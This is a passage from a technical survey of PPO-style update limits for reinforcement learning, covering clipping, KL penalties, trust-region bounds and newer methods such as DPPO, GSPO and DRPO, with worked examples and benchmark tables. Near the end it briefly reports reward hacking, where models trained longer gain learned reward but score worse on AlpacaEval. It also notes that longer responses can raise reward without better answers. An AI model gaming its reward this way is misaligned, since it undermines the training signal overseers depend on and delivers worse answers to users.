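The gradient disappears when the minimum selects the clipped term, because that term is constant. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this happens only when the policy has already moved the action's probability in the desired direction, past the edge of the interval. For example, if a token with a positive advantage is already 30% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. If the token has become 30% less likely, it still produces a gradient, because its probability moved in the wrong direction.

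The minimum preserves that correction. A good token can lose probability because of updates for other samples. With the clipped term alone, it would then contribute a constant 0.8 and have no gradient to raise its probability again. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested PPO without the minimum on simulated robots, and this version failed on every task.

Taking the minimum also makes the clipped objective a lower bound on the surrogate, but not on the true reward, because the surrogate can overestimate that reward once the policy starts visiting different states.

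When a ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient pushing it back is no stronger than usual. *Directional-Clamp PPO* (2025) makes the objective steeper there, so the ratio returns towards 1 faster.

### The adaptive KL penalty

Schulman and colleagues also proposed a version that subtracts a penalty for the KL divergence from the old policy:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\rho_t A_t - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

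A fixed coefficient $\beta$ is hard to choose, as it was for TRPO, and the right value can also change during a run. The adaptive version therefore sets a target for the divergence, optimises the objective for several epochs and then measures the average divergence on the batch. It halves $\beta$ if the measured divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles $\beta$ if it is above 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01 nats, a measured divergence of 0.02 doubles the coefficient and one of 0.005 halves it.

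The new penalty coefficient applies only to the next update, so an update that overshoots the target is not undone. Schulman and colleagues found that updates rarely missed the target by much, and that the coefficient adjusted quickly when they did. This penalty is separate from the usual RLHF penalty for departing from the reference policy.

### The 2017 comparison

Schulman and colleagues compared these limits on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million time steps per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged the 21 runs for each setting.

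| Limit on the update | Best average score | Scores at other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.82, with a clip range of 0.2 | 0.76 at 0.1; 0.70 at 0.3 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.74, with a target of 0.01 | 0.68 at 0.003; 0.71 at 0.03 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.72, with a coefficient of 3 | 0.62 at 0.3; 0.71 at 1; 0.69 at 10 |
| No limit | −0.39 | – |

The results strongly support limiting the update in some way. Even the worst fixed KL penalty scored 0.62, while the average without a limit was negative because the score on one task, HalfCheetah, was far below the random policy's. The evidence that clipping is better than a KL penalty is much weaker. The best clipping setting beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, but clipping at 0.3 scored below that penalty, and three seeds per task are few for a difference this small.

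According to *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020), researchers have made little use of the KL versions of PPO because of the 2017 comparison. The paper's own method has a similar KL-penalised update and significantly outperformed PPO in its experiments. One difference is that this method uses the entire batch for every gradient step, while the 2017 version used minibatches. The KL penalty may therefore have done poorly in 2017 partly because of how it was implemented.

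### The first step has no limit

Before the first update on a batch, the current and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping affects no sample. As Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, the first step is therefore the same as a step on the unclipped surrogate. Its size depends on the gradient, the learning rate and the optimiser, not on the clip range.

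In the earlier three-token example, one step with a learning rate of 0.5 raised token B's probability from 0.300 to 0.427, a ratio of 1.42. That is far outside the clipping interval, even though the objective included clipping. The KL penalty would not have limited this step either, because the divergence has zero slope at the old policy.

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, built a small test in which such a step ruins the policy. The action was a single number, and the reward had a peak near −0.9 and was pure noise outside the range from −1.0 to −0.8. The policy, a bell curve, moved quickly to the peak and narrowed, then after about ten rounds drifted off and lost the reward. The narrower a bell curve is, the larger the gradient from a sample far from its centre, so one noisy reward can move the policy out of the good range.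 The narrow policy then has almost no chance of returning. A softmax over tokens does not have this weakness, because the gradient of a log probability never exceeds 1 on any logit. A softmax policy still depends on the learning rate to keep the first step small.

In language-model training too, according to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first update on each batch is the plain policy gradient, and clipping can act only on changes that later updates make within the batch. If a run takes a single step per batch and computes ratios relative to the weights at the start of that step, clipping never acts.

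Whether clipping takes effect can even depend on the software. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) used two common training libraries, verl and TRL. verl takes a separate step on each minibatch, so the probability ratios move away from 1 during the first pass through the data. TRL takes one step on the whole batch unless the user sets it to reuse the data. The same nominal recipe can therefore trigger clipping in verl but never in TRL.

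### A ratio outside the interval can stay there or move further

Once token B's ratio reaches 1.42, its own gradient is zero, so B's term in the objective no longer pushes the ratio up but doesn't pull it back to 1.2 either. If B is the only sample and the optimiser keeps no memory of earlier gradients, the ratio stays at 1.42 for the remaining steps.

A real batch has other samples, and they all update the same network parameters. Suppose the same good token appears in two similar contexts, with a ratio of 1.25 in the first and 1.10 in the second. Only the second contributes a gradient, but the resulting step will usually make the token more likely in both contexts.

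Wang and colleagues turned this into a short proof that clipping is not a hard bound. Let $g$ be the gradient of the clipped objective over the whole batch. After a small step of size $\eta$ along $g$, the ratio of sample $t$ is

$$\rho_t(\theta+\eta g) \approx \rho_t(\theta) + \eta\, g^\top\nabla_\theta\rho_t(\theta)$$

Clipping removes sample $t$'s own contribution to $g$, but the other samples' contributions can still point the same way as $\nabla_\theta\rho_t$. If a good action's ratio is already above 1.2 and $g^\top\nabla_\theta\rho_t$ is positive, any small enough step along $g$ raises the ratio further. Likewise, if a bad action's ratio is already below 0.8 and the product is negative, such a step lowers it further. Over a million samples, Wang and colleagues found that the total gradient pushed the ratio further out of range for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. Optimisers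 with momentum add to the effect because they continue for a while in the direction of earlier gradients.

### Actions that the batch does not contain

The objective uses only the sampled action's probability ratio. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only B. An update that changes these probabilities to 0.6999, 0.3 and 0.0001 leaves B's ratio at exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy is 1.35 nats, over a hundred times TRPO's usual limit. As C's probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without bound. Wang and colleagues proved that such unbounded divergence is possible whenever there are at least three actions.

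Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, object that the theorem concerns an extreme case with a single sample. Over many samples, half the average distance of the ratio from 1 estimates the average total variation (TV) distance between the policies. If all ratios did stay between 0.8 and 1.2, the average TV distance would be at most 0.1. This is a fair defence of clipping as a limit on the average. But a batch of language-model rollouts usually contains only one sampled token for each state, so even an accurate average gives little information about the change in any particular state.

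The probability of an unsampled action can also shrink over several updates, without any single large change. Hsu and colleagues gave a policy 100 actions. Half had a reward of zero, one had an average reward of 1, and the rest had rewards around 0.5. If a batch happens to miss the best action, the middling ones look better than average, and PPO raises their probabilities as far as the clip range allows. Since probabilities sum to 1, this tends to lower the best action's probability. After several rounds the policy hardly ever samples that action, so its reward can no longer correct the mistake. Standard PPO got stuck on middling actions in about half of the runs.

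### How far the ratios went, and whether clipping mattered

Several groups measured these effects on simulated robots. With a clip range of 0.2, Wang and colleagues recorded maximum ratios above 4 on all their tasks. On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30% of all ratios were outside the clipping interval at the end of an update. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) found ratios from 0.007 to 4.48 on a four-legged walking task, even with a clip range of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell to zero over the run. The spread of ratios widened as they added epochs.

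On the Humanoid task, Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO's largest ratios were consistently over the limit, but the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed under control compared with TRPO's bound of 0.07. The same was true on held-out data. TRPO also exceeded the ratio limit, as expected, since it constrains only the average divergence. The maximum ratio can be large even when the average change is small, so neither measure can replace the other.

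In their main experiment, Engstrom and colleagues tested where PPO's advantage over TRPO came from. The standard PPO program contained nine additions that the 2017 paper mentioned only in passing or left out, such as rescaling rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and initialising the weights in a special way. The researchers trained at least 80 agents for each average below.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
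|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the usual additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with clipping only | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with similar additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without clipping, additions tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions raised PPO's score by 17% to 20%. Without them, PPO and TRPO were close on two of the three tasks, but with them TRPO was well ahead on Humanoid. The additions also changed the size of the updates. Mean KL divergence rose throughout training in plain PPO, but with the additions it peaked about halfway and then fell.

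The last row of the table fits the usual account of PPO least well, because the version without clipping beat the version with clipping alone on every task. Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because training failed on all their tasks when they removed clipping or widened the clipping range to 0.6.

A likely explanation is the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for PPO without clipping, and selected learning rates four to eight times lower than those for standard PPO. These lower rates still limited the size of the unclipped version's updates. Together, the two studies suggest that something has to keep updates small, and that clipping is one of several ways to do it.

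These measurements do not transfer directly to language models. The robot policies chose continuous actions and took hundreds of steps per batch, while RLHF often takes between one and four. In their 2025 study of value estimation, Wang and colleagues found that PPO did stay within its ratio limit when it went through each batch only once. But the clip range does matter for language models that learn from old data. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that tight clipping kept such training stable but discarded much of the signal, while loose clipping led to fast early gains and then collapse.

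### Stopping early and taking smaller steps

Many PPO implementations estimate the average KL divergence from the old policy after each epoch or minibatch. If it exceeds a threshold, they skip the remaining steps and collect new data. This helps limit the change that accumulates over repeated steps, including change from samples already outside the clipping interval.

Early stopping acts only after the limit has been crossed. In the three-token example, the first step produces a divergence of 0.036 nats. A threshold of 0.01 would prevent a second step, but the policy would keep the first one unless the program restored the old weights. TRPO's line search, by contrast, tests a step before accepting it. Early stopping also relies on an average, so a drastic change in a few states can fail to trigger it.

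Sun and colleagues replaced clipping with early stopping. Their method optimises the unclipped surrogate, computes the average distance of the ratios from 1 after every epoch, and stops when this average passes a threshold. They derived a lower bound on improvement that contains the same average, but they set the threshold by experiment because the bound's coefficient would make the steps too small. The method outperformed PPO across many robot-control tasks.

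A lower learning rate limits the first step directly, which neither clipping nor early stopping can do. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues combined clipping with a learning rate adjusted according to the KL divergence for their most difficult demonstrations, in which a simulated humanoid had to run, steer and get up after falling. But smaller steps slow training and do not solve the problem of unsampled actions. In the test with 100 actions, Hsu and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 100, and PPO with clipping still failed in 15% of runs. A KL penalty with the current policy as the first argument succeeded in all 20 runs.

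*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) separates the size of an update from the calculation of its direction. The method runs PPO on a batch as usual, then multiplies the total parameter change by a constant before collecting new data. A constant below 1 shrinks the update, which may have gone too far, and a constant above 1 extends it. Tuning the constant raised scores 5% to 10% above a carefully tuned PPO baseline on two of three groups of tasks.

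Tan and colleagues also mention a theoretical defence of the clipped objective. A framework called mirror learning guarantees steady improvement and convergence for this objective, even though the objective defines no formal trust region. The guarantees assume that each update maximises the objective exactly. PPO instead takes a limited number of noisy gradient steps, and the failures above arise in those steps.

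### A penalty that pulls the ratio back

Another remedy is to change the objective so that its gradient moves a ratio outside the interval back towards it. Wang and colleagues did this in 2019 by reversing the slope of the objective beyond the limit. Their final version, Truly PPO, applies a KL penalty only when the divergence in a state exceeds a threshold and the sample's term in the objective has improved. It scored about 15% higher than PPO on Hopper and 25% higher on Walker2d, but slightly lower on Swimmer.

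Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), by Xie and colleagues, uses a quadratic penalty from the start:

$$L^{\text{SPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2\right]$$

For an advantage of +1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the slope with respect to the ratio is $1 - 5(\rho_t - 1)$. It is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3. Each sample's best ratio is at the same boundary as in PPO, but the incentive to move towards it fades gradually and reverses beyond it. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* notes that in PPO, a tiny change in the ratio near the boundary can switch a token's gradient off entirely.

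The penalty is not a hard bound either. Its slope is zero at a ratio of 1, so SPO's first step is the same as PPO's, and token B's ratio again reaches 1.42. The penalty then pulls B back, but a second step at the same learning rate is so large that it overshoots, and B's probability falls from 0.427 to 0.27, a ratio of 0.89.

On six simulated robot tasks, Xie and colleagues compared policy networks of three and seven layers. For each run, they recorded the highest batch average of the ratios' distance from 1. With three layers, PPO's figure stayed below 0.23 on four tasks but exceeded 2,500 on the other two. PPO scored higher than SPO on three of the six. With seven layers, PPO's figure was above 100 on all six tasks, while SPO's stayed below 0.2, and SPO scored higher on every task. However, they kept the other settings fixed when they deepened the network, so the learning rate may simply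 have been too high for the deeper PPO policies.

Çağatan and colleagues applied the same penalty to language models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using each batch up to 16 times. When training started from the base models, clipped GRPO collapsed at eight uses for the two smaller models, while the largest lasted until 16. With the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model remained stable throughout and the other two broke down at 16. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems was about the same for both methods. On simpler word problems, the smallest and largest models did worse with the penalty, apparently because they more often left answers unfinished or switched language.

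In an RLHF experiment on Llama 3 8B, the differences were larger. Clipping lowered the score on a test of exact instruction-following from 59.6 to 47.0, while the penalty lowered it to 55.6. The average on six general benchmarks fell by 12% with clipping and by 4% with the penalty. Response length was stable with the penalty but grew with clipping. Longer responses are a common way to gain reward without improving the answer.

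However, the reward rose more slowly with the penalty, so the model may have retained some of its ability because it changed less overall. Stopping the clipped run earlier might have had the same effect. Çağatan and colleagues also point out that the two objectives are equivalent when training takes only one step on each fresh batch. The size of the update then depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the advantages.

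## Measuring update size over large vocabularies and long responses

A single token's probability ratio is a poor measure of how far a language model's policy has moved, because the model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, most with tiny probabilities, and makes thousands of such choices in one response. The robot policies in the early PPO tests chose only a few numbers at each step.

### Rare and common tokens

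*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes in a token's probability. In the first, the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio of new to old probability is 100, far above PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2, so PPO stops rewarding the increase almost at once, even though the whole change moves less than one percentage point of probability. In the second, the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, just inside the lower limit of 0.8, so PPO does not clip the change, even though it moves 19 percentage points to other tokens.

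The reason is that clipping relies on a very noisy estimate. Half the ratio's distance from 1 equals the total variation (TV) distance only on average, but PPO checks the ratio for just one sampled token. Suppose that in the first example all the other tokens shrink in proportion, so the true TV is 0.0099. One draw in 10,000 picks the rare token and gives an estimate of 49.5, although TV cannot exceed 1. Every other draw gives about 0.005, so the estimates average to 0.0099.

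Rare tokens are common when counted together. In text sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open model with 30 billion parameters, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* found that 7.8% of tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less.

No fixed interval for the probability ratio suits both low-probability and high-probability tokens. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08, which an upper limit of 1.2 allows to rise by only 0.016. Allowing a rise of 0.4 would require an upper limit of about 6. For a token at 0.8, that limit would allow a rise of 4.0, although the probability can rise by at most 0.2.

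Qi and colleagues tested whether clipping rare tokens slows learning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, and removed the clipping limits for tokens that the behaviour policy had given a probability below 0.1. Removing both the upper and lower limits made the reward rise substantially faster, and worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper limit kept the model's choices varied but sped up learning only a little. Removing only the lower limit gave fast early progress, then a decline as the policy concentrated its probability on fewer tokens.

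Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that clipping affected most often. Numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since" were prominent, which led them to conclude that clipping interferes with tokens that matter for reasoning. The lists are weaker evidence than the training runs because they count occurrences instead of rates, so "the" and the comma also rank high.

### Small changes multiply over a long response

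Suppose each of the 1,000 tokens in a response has a ratio of 1.01. No token is near a clipping limit, but the probability of the whole response has risen by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, because it is the product of the token probabilities.

The surrogate objective adds the token changes instead of multiplying them. For a response $y$ with a single reward $R(y)$ at the end and no discounting, the predicted gain in the version of Qi and colleagues is

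$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts from }\mu}\Big[\sum_t (\rho_t-1)\,R(y)\Big]$$

where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the current one. In the example, the sum is 10. The exact factor is the product of the ratios minus 1, or about 21,000. Other responses must have become less likely, so some of the error cancels in the average. Two bounds limit what remains:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu) \;\ge\; G(\pi) - 2R_{\max}\,T(T-1)\,\alpha^2$$

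$$J(\pi)-J(\mu) \;\ge\; G(\pi) - 4R_{\max}\,\bar{D}$$

Here $T$ is the maximum response length, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $\alpha$ is the largest TV in any state, as in TRPO's theorem. $\bar{D}$ is the sum of the token-level TVs along a response, averaged over responses from the behaviour policy.

Both bounds come from one exact formula. The true gain multiplies each token's $\rho_t - 1$ by the ratio for everything that follows it, and the surrogate leaves that factor out, so the error at each token is the change in that token's probability times the change in the rest of the response. The first bound allows the rest to change by up to $\alpha$ for each remaining token, so the total grows with the square of the response length. The second bound uses only the fact that no TV can exceed 1.

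The two bounds can differ enormously. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policies differ in only one state, where the TV is 0.1, and one response in ten reaches that state. Then $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\bar{D}$ is 0.01. The first bound subtracts 19,980 from the predicted gain, which makes it useless, and the second subtracts 0.04. Even for a response of eight tokens, the first bound would subtract more than the largest possible reward.

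The first bound is better when the changes are tiny and spread evenly across tokens. If every token has a TV of 0.00001, $\bar{D}$ is again 0.01 and the second bound still subtracts 0.04, but the first subtracts only 0.0002. The second bound also depends indirectly on length, because $\bar{D}$ is a sum over tokens. An average TV of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens, so the bound subtracts 4.

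Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived further bounds from the KL divergence. For a response of 4,096 tokens, a reward of at most 1 and a largest token-level KL divergence of 0.0001 nats, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677, because it grows with the square of the length. Their first improvement applies Pinsker's inequality once to all the preceding text instead of token by token, and reduces the bound to 35.0. Another improvement uses the KL divergence of the whole response, and limits the error to 8.2 if that divergence is 0.01 nats.

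They call this the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses, but 8.2 is still eight times the largest possible reward. In the abstract of the conference version, Li, Liu and colleagues claim only that their method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds", which fits these numbers better. The bound that gives 35.0 would fall below 1 only if the largest token-level divergence were under about 0.000003 nats. A third bound uses the average TV at each position and is never looser than the second bound of Qi and colleagues, so it can be informative when most tokens hardly change.

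### Wider limits and capped weights

The simplest response to the problem of rare tokens is to raise PPO's upper limit. DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, sets the clipping interval to 0.8–1.28. A token's probability can then rise from 0.0001 to 0.000128 before clipping takes effect, instead of to 0.00012. The permitted change is still tiny because it is proportional to the old probability.

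Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, give a reason for the asymmetry. They limit a common single-sample estimate of the KL divergence, $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, and prove that this is the same as clipping $\rho$ to an interval that extends further above 1 than below it. If the lower end is 0.8, the upper end is about 1.23. The interval is derived from the KL limit instead of picked by hand, but it is still the same for every token.

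CISPO, which MiniMax introduced in 2025, caps the ratio that multiplies each token's gradient, but never removes the gradient. With a cap of 5, a token with a ratio of 100 gets a weight of 5. The cap limits how much one sample can influence a step, but not how far the policy can move over several steps.

### One ratio for the whole response

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), from *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean:

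$$s(\theta) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\right)^{1/T}$$

In the example with 1,000 ratios of 1.01, $s$ is 1.01, while the product of the ratios is about 21,000. GSPO clips the response as a unit, so all its tokens stop contributing to the gradient together. The argument is that the reward also applies to the whole response. Without the root, a few tokens could change the ratio dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping intervals. GSPO's intervals differ from GRPO's by orders of magnitude because the two methods define the ratio differently.

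Taking the root also removes information about which tokens changed. *HISPO* (2026) shows in its gradient formula that GSPO multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor. If one token out of 1,000 falls to a hundredth of its former probability and the others don't change, $s$ is 0.995, the same as if every token had become half a percent less likely. Opposite changes can also cancel. With 500 ratios of 1.25 and 500 of 0.8, $s$ is exactly 1. *HISPO* proposes a compromise that divides the response into segments.

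$s$ is also not a correct importance weight. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, like a single token's ratio, it is biased, though it has less variance than the full product of ratios. The paper instead weights each token by a cumulative ratio, the product of the ratios up to that point, which is unbiased and has less variance than the full product. In the example, the tenth token would get a weight of 1.10, but the last would still get 21,000.

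### Discarding whole responses

Li, Liu and colleagues propose trust region masking, which drops an entire response from the update if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. They argue that masking individual tokens cannot restore the improvement bound, because removing a token from the gradient changes neither policy, so the largest divergence between them stays the same.

But discarding a response does not change the policies either. The guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every state the model can reach, including states absent from the batch. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that an acceptance rate above 70% gives reasonable confidence that this condition holds, yet every rejected response contains a state that violates it. The mask is therefore better understood as a filter for unreliable data than as a way to restore the guarantee.

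It worked as a filter in their experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, with sampling and training software that computed slightly different probabilities. Training with standard clipping collapsed and was less stable than importance weighting without clipping. Masking kept training stable with a limit of either 0.05 nats on the largest divergence in a response or 0.001 nats on the average. Training collapsed when either limit was doubled and used alone, but not when both doubled limits were used together. The limits therefore need careful tuning, and they are far too large for the fixed bounds to be meaningful.

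Long responses are also more likely to contain a violation. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, a 100-token response would be kept 90% of the time and a 4,096-token response only 1.7% of the time. The model would then learn mainly from short responses. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this bias and propose a variant that adjusts for length.

### Limiting the probability that moves

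Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), the method of Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's token-by-token structure but changes the rule for removing a token's gradient. DPPO removes the gradient if the update would move the token's probability further from the behaviour policy's and the divergence between the two policies in that state already exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Like PPO, it never blocks a change back towards the behaviour policy's probability.

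Computing the full divergence would require storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. The binary version of DPPO divides the vocabulary into the sampled token and everything else. The TV is then just the absolute change in the sampled token's probability:

$$D_{\text{TV}}^{\text{binary}} = |\pi(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s)|$$

The same two-way split gives the KL divergence. In the table below, the first example has a positive advantage and the second a negative one.

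| Rule | What it limits | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, interval 0.8–1.2 | Token's ratio | Removes gradient | Keeps gradient |
| DAPO, interval 0.8–1.28 | Token's ratio | Removes gradient | Keeps gradient |
| CISPO, cap of 5 | Weight of the gradient | Keeps it, at a weight of 5 | Keeps gradient |
| DPPO, binary TV of 0.15 | Probability moved | Keeps gradient | Removes gradient |
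| DPPO, binary TV of 0.2 | Probability moved | Keeps gradient | Keeps gradient |
| DPPO, binary KL of 0.05 | KL divergence after the two-way split | Keeps gradient | Removes gradient |

Qi and colleagues used a TV threshold of 0.2 in most of their larger experiments. At that setting, DPPO does not block a fall in a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, which is the example they use to show what is wrong with PPO. Their thresholds are also too loose for their theorem. If two tokens in each response have a TV of 0.15, the second bound subtracts 1.2 from the predicted gain, which is more than the largest possible reward when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

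The binary divergence never exceeds the true one, and it can be zero even when the distribution has changed. In the earlier three-token example, the sampled token B stayed at 0.3 while C fell from 0.2 to 0.0001. The binary TV is zero, but the true TV is about 0.2. DPPO's top-K version reduces this problem by tracking the $K$ most likely tokens and the sampled token separately, and grouping only the rest. In one RLHF run, the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so grouping the rest could conceal very little change. Even so, the top-K version performed about the same as the binary one.

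*BandPO* reaches nearly the same rule by starting instead with a limit on the full divergence. It then finds the largest and smallest ratios that any policy within that limit could give a particular token. At either extreme, all the other tokens keep their relative proportions, so a search over the whole vocabulary reduces to one equation in one unknown. With a KL limit of 0.1 nats, the token with probability 0.08 can rise to about 0.25, whereas ordinary clipping would stop rewarding increases beyond 0.096.

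For TV, the resulting interval is identical to DPPO's binary rule. Any policy within the divergence limit keeps each token within its interval, but a policy can keep the sampled token within its interval and still exceed the limit by moving probability among other tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues report better results than GRPO and DAPO's asymmetric clipping on mathematics benchmarks, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

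### Which updates caused training to collapse

Qi and colleagues tested whether the low learning rates used for language models, often around one millionth, keep updates small enough without any further limit. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which the model could solve before training, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. In each round, the model wrote eight responses to each of 64 problems, and the algorithm took four gradient steps.

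Plain importance weighting and CISPO, the two methods that did not limit policy change, collapsed, and CISPO collapsed sooner. Qi and colleagues suspect that CISPO's cap on importance weights weakens the signal from rare tokens. DPPO remained stable and reached nearly perfect accuracy, provided it measured policy change relative to the behaviour policy.

To find the cause, the researchers took the unlimited method and added the narrowest mask that would stabilise it. The mask removed a token's gradient only if the token had a negative advantage and its probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates, but removing them prevented the collapse, while raising the threshold to 0.8 did not. This intervention is stronger evidence of the cause than the correlation they also found between the share of such updates and swings in the reward. Their explanation is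 that heavy penalties on tokens the model considers likely damage what it has learned, but they did not test this directly.

The experiment is good evidence that training needs some limit even at a tiny learning rate, but it does not show that DPPO's limit is better than PPO's. If a token's probability has fallen by at least 0.5, its ratio is at most 0.5, so ordinary clipping relative to the behaviour policy would have removed the same gradients.

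The evidence for DPPO over PPO comes from larger experiments. Qi and colleagues trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems, in five different set-ups. DPPO learned faster and reached a higher final score than GRPO with asymmetric clipping in all five. GRPO collapsed in one set-up and CISPO in another.

### Results with a learned reward

Qi and colleagues also compared DPPO and GRPO on open-ended tasks with a reward model. They trained Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two public preference datasets, and DPPO reached a higher learned reward in both cases.

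Qi and colleagues evaluated a further Qwen3-4B run on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers to general instructions. After 150 steps, the learned reward was 51.3 for DPPO and 36.7 for GRPO, and their length-adjusted win rates were 80.9% and 77.1%, up from 59.4% for the starting model. After 450 steps, the rewards had risen to 70.3 and 45.2, but the later models did worse on AlpacaEval. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model.

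A higher learned reward is not proof of better alignment. After 150 steps, DPPO led by 40% in learned reward but by less than four percentage points in win rate. Qi and colleagues compared the 150-step models because later ones scored worse on the same benchmark, so the published scores are somewhat flattering. The benchmark measures which answers a model judge prefers, not safety.

### A smooth penalty on probability changes

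DPPO's mask, like PPO's clipping, switches a gradient off abruptly and does not pull the token back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* replaces the mask with a quadratic penalty and calls the method divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO):

$$L^{\text{DRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\mu(a_t\mid s_t)\,(\rho_t-1)^2\right]$$

DRPO uses the formula from Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) with one extra factor, the token's old probability $\mu$, so the penalty depends on $D$, the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, instead of the ratio. DRPO multiplies the token's usual gradient by $1-D/\delta$ if the update would increase $D$, and by $1+D/\delta$ if it would reduce $D$. The first factor becomes negative when $D$ exceeds the threshold $\delta$.

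The extra factor matters most for rare tokens. With a threshold of 0.2 for both methods, SPO gives the token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 a weight of −494, which pushes its probability back down strongly. DRPO gives it a weight of 0.95, because its probability has risen by only about 0.01.

The paper compares the methods in six settings, with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and both normal and reduced numerical precision. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six. GRPO and SPO often collapsed at low precision. The objective with no limit did well in some settings, where a hard mask or ratio limit could even lower performance. In three of the six, however, its performance dropped; in the clearest case, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 25% to 17%. It may be hard to tell in advance which runs need a limit.

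The explanation for DRPO's success is less certain than the results. The paper attributes most of the gain to the pull back towards the boundary, but it gives the threshold in these runs as 12.5. If that is the $\delta$ in the formula, the weights can only range from 0.92 to 1.08, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. DRPO would then never pull a token back and would hardly differ from the objective with no limit. The reported number may be on a different scale.

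### One framework for comparing the rules

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, from October 2026, classifies many of these rules by how they measure the difference between policies, such as with TV or KL, and how they estimate it from one sampled token. PPO uses the ratio alone. The binary estimate uses the split between the sampled token and all other tokens. A new "atomic" estimate uses only the sampled token's contribution, weighted by its probability under the old policy.

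In this scheme, PPO and GRPO limit TV using the ratio alone, while DPPO limits TV using the binary estimate. DAPO roughly corresponds to limiting KL using the ratio alone. The single-sample KL term, $-\log\rho$, is negative whenever the ratio is above 1, so limiting it directly would set no upper limit on the ratio. The paper instead limits $|\log\rho|$, which keeps the ratio between about 0.8 and 1.26.

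The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each rule and averaged its scores over four mathematics and four programming benchmarks. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* reports these results, among others:

| Rule | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (TV, ratio alone) | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| CISPO | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| DAPO (KL, ratio alone) | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| GSPO | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| TV, atomic | 36.3 | 54.9 |
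| KL, binary | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| DPPO (TV, binary) | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| KL, atomic | 41.5 | 59.7 |

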